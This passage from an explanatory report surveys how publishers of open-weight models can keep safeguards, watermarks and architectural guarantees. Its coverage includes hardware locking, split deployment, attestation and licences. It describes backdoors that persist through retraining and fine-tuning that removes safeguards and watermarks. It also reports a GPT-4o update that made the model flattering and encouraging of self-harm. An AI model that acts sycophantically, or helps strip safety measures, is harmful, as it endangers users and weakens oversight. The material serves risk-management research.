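Some services give customers more control. Customers of Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for models with published weights, write the loss function and the training loop, while the company's computers carry out the calculations. Tinker supports only LoRA, so the provider still decides what form the changes take, but the customer decides whether to keep any protection that depends on the loss. Customers can also download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. They then hold the weights themselves,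 and the provider no longer controls the graph.

### Published weights in the publisher's code

Users who run the publisher's code unchanged get its architectural guarantees, such as MACE's rotation symmetry, even if they don't know about them. This is valuable because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to break those guarantees.

Structure that users don't want can be just as durable. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that malicious structure hidden in a model's graph can persist even after retraining on clean data. A user who relies on a publisher's code for its guarantees therefore also has to trust the rest of that code.

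Some protections are in the code around the network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several organisations have released separate safety models alongside their language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A filter of this kind can check the answers of any fine-tuned version of the language model, but only if the user chooses to run it.

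### Watermarks in code and in weights

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated images or text that lets people identify their source. The image generator Stable Diffusion originally added its watermark in a separate step after producing the image, and users could easily switch that step off. Some text watermarks have the same weakness because they depend on special code for choosing each token.

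Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, therefore trained the watermark into the weights. They fine-tuned the decoder, the last part of an image generator, which turns internal values into pixels. After about a minute of fine-tuning, every image it produced contained the same 48-bit pattern, which a separate network can read. The graph stayed the same, so there is no watermarking step to remove.

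To test an image, the detector counts how many of the 48 bits match. An unrelated image matches each bit with a probability of 1/2. If at least 41 bits must match, an unrelated image passes by chance about 3 times in 10 million. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, with an expected false alarm rate of one in a billion. The detector still recognised 99% of unmodified images and 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their original size.

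The publisher can also give each customer a copy with a different pattern. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that, with 100,000 possible customers, the method would trace an unmodified image to the right customer 98% of the time. They extrapolated this figure from 1,000 models.

The watermark in the code works for any weights, so it is an architectural guarantee of the whole program. The watermark in the weights is a learned property, so it can survive changes to the code but may be lost when the weights change.

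| Change | Watermark in the code | Watermark in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the same code | Stays | Can fade |
| Same weights in different code | Disappears unless the new code adds it | Stays |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that fine-tuning can remove the trained watermark while preserving image quality. A watermark can also become undetectable without anyone intending it. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning had this effect on current watermarks. They add that there is no standard test of how long watermarks last through several of these changes in sequence.

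A publisher could put one watermark in the code and another in the weights. The one in the code would survive fine-tuning, and the one in the weights would survive a move to another program, but someone who fine-tuned the weights and moved them could still lose both.

### What a publisher can expect from weight holders

Once someone runs the weights in their own code, the embedding argument applies, and they don't have to preserve any property of the original graph. The publisher also can't correct the problem afterward. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

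Casper and colleagues conclude that sufficient fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a publisher can only hope to make harmful changes difficult enough, and it isn't clear how difficult that is. Even if undoing the safeguards takes thousands of training steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues see more promise in filtering the pretraining data, at least for technical knowledge, and think that several imperfect safeguards together could reduce the risk substantially.

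Developers have reported little work on safeguards against harmful modification. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what would happen if someone deliberately fine-tuned the model to be harmful. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist modification. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have done more than they documented, but also point out that companies currently have little incentive to develop these safeguards.

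### Keeping part of the model out of reach

Several proposals would extend the provider's control to models that people run on their own computers. One is hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips. For example, a publisher could distribute encrypted weights that only a certified chip can decrypt, and the chip would run them only in approved code. The guarantee would then hold even against someone deliberately trying to remove it, but only if nobody can extract the weights from the chip and no unencrypted copy leaks. Anyone who received a leaked copy could run the weights in modified code.

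Hardware locking would also require every user to have the right hardware. Casper and colleagues consider this a serious barrier, especially for developers with few resources, and say that the method could help in niche applications at best.

Homomorphic encryption relies on mathematics instead of secure chips to let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The publisher would release an encrypted model, but only the publisher could encrypt inputs for it, so users would have to send each input to the publisher first. This assumes that the encryption is secure and that users accept the extra computation. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while even a small language model today has billions.

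In a split deployment, the publisher releases some layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. A rule that the private layers enforce then holds for everyone who uses them. But users could try to train replacements for the missing layers with methods like distillation, and attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model. Keeping more layers private might make reconstruction harder, though researchers don't know by how much. The split also slows down language models, because the user's computer and the publisher's servers have to communicate for every token.

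Casper and colleagues don't count any of these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. The proposals prevent people from holding the weights, and they do nothing about weights that are already public. None of the model reports in the review mentions using one.

### Proving what is running

Other proposals don't prevent weight holders from changing the graph, but let honest ones prove that they haven't. Attestation is a signed statement, typically from a secure chip, about which program a computer is running. For example, a hospital could require it from a company that analyses its scans. This assumes that the chip is trustworthy, the statement covers the whole program, and the hospital insists on seeing it. It wouldn't stop the company from running a different program for other customers. Childress and colleagues list cryptographic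 attestation of models as a direction for future work.

A signed model file gives a weaker assurance. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. Recipients who check the signature and know which public key to trust can detect a damaged or altered download, but the signature doesn't restrict what they do with the file afterward.

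Signatures are more useful for architectural guarantees than for learned properties. Suppose the publisher of Model A signs only the code that computes w|x|. Anyone can then fine-tune w and pass on the new weights with the signed code, and the next recipient can verify the code and know that the model is even. A learned property needs a signature on the weights as well. Fine-tuning invalidates that signature, so somebody has to test the new weights and sign them. Attestation is also more useful for architectural guarantees, because it could establish them from the graph alone.

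Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a stated procedure, such as leaving out certain data, without revealing the data. It would give recipients evidence about a model's learned properties, but Casper and colleagues report that it currently takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training examples. It also works best for simple facts about the training, so it could show that a developer carried out safety training but not that the training worked.

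The review doesn't examine signed files or hardware attestation, so it leaves open how many publishers use them.

Licences are already common and require no special technology. A publisher can forbid users to remove a safeguard, or require them to keep a constraint when they share a modified copy. To enforce these terms, the publisher has to find out about a violation, identify the person responsible, and be able to take legal action where that person lives. Comparing the weights of two models can help show that one came from the other, but Casper and colleagues say that existing methods can't yet trace models with several parents or copies distilled into a different architecture. Licences are therefore most likely to bind companies that operate openly and have something to lose in court.
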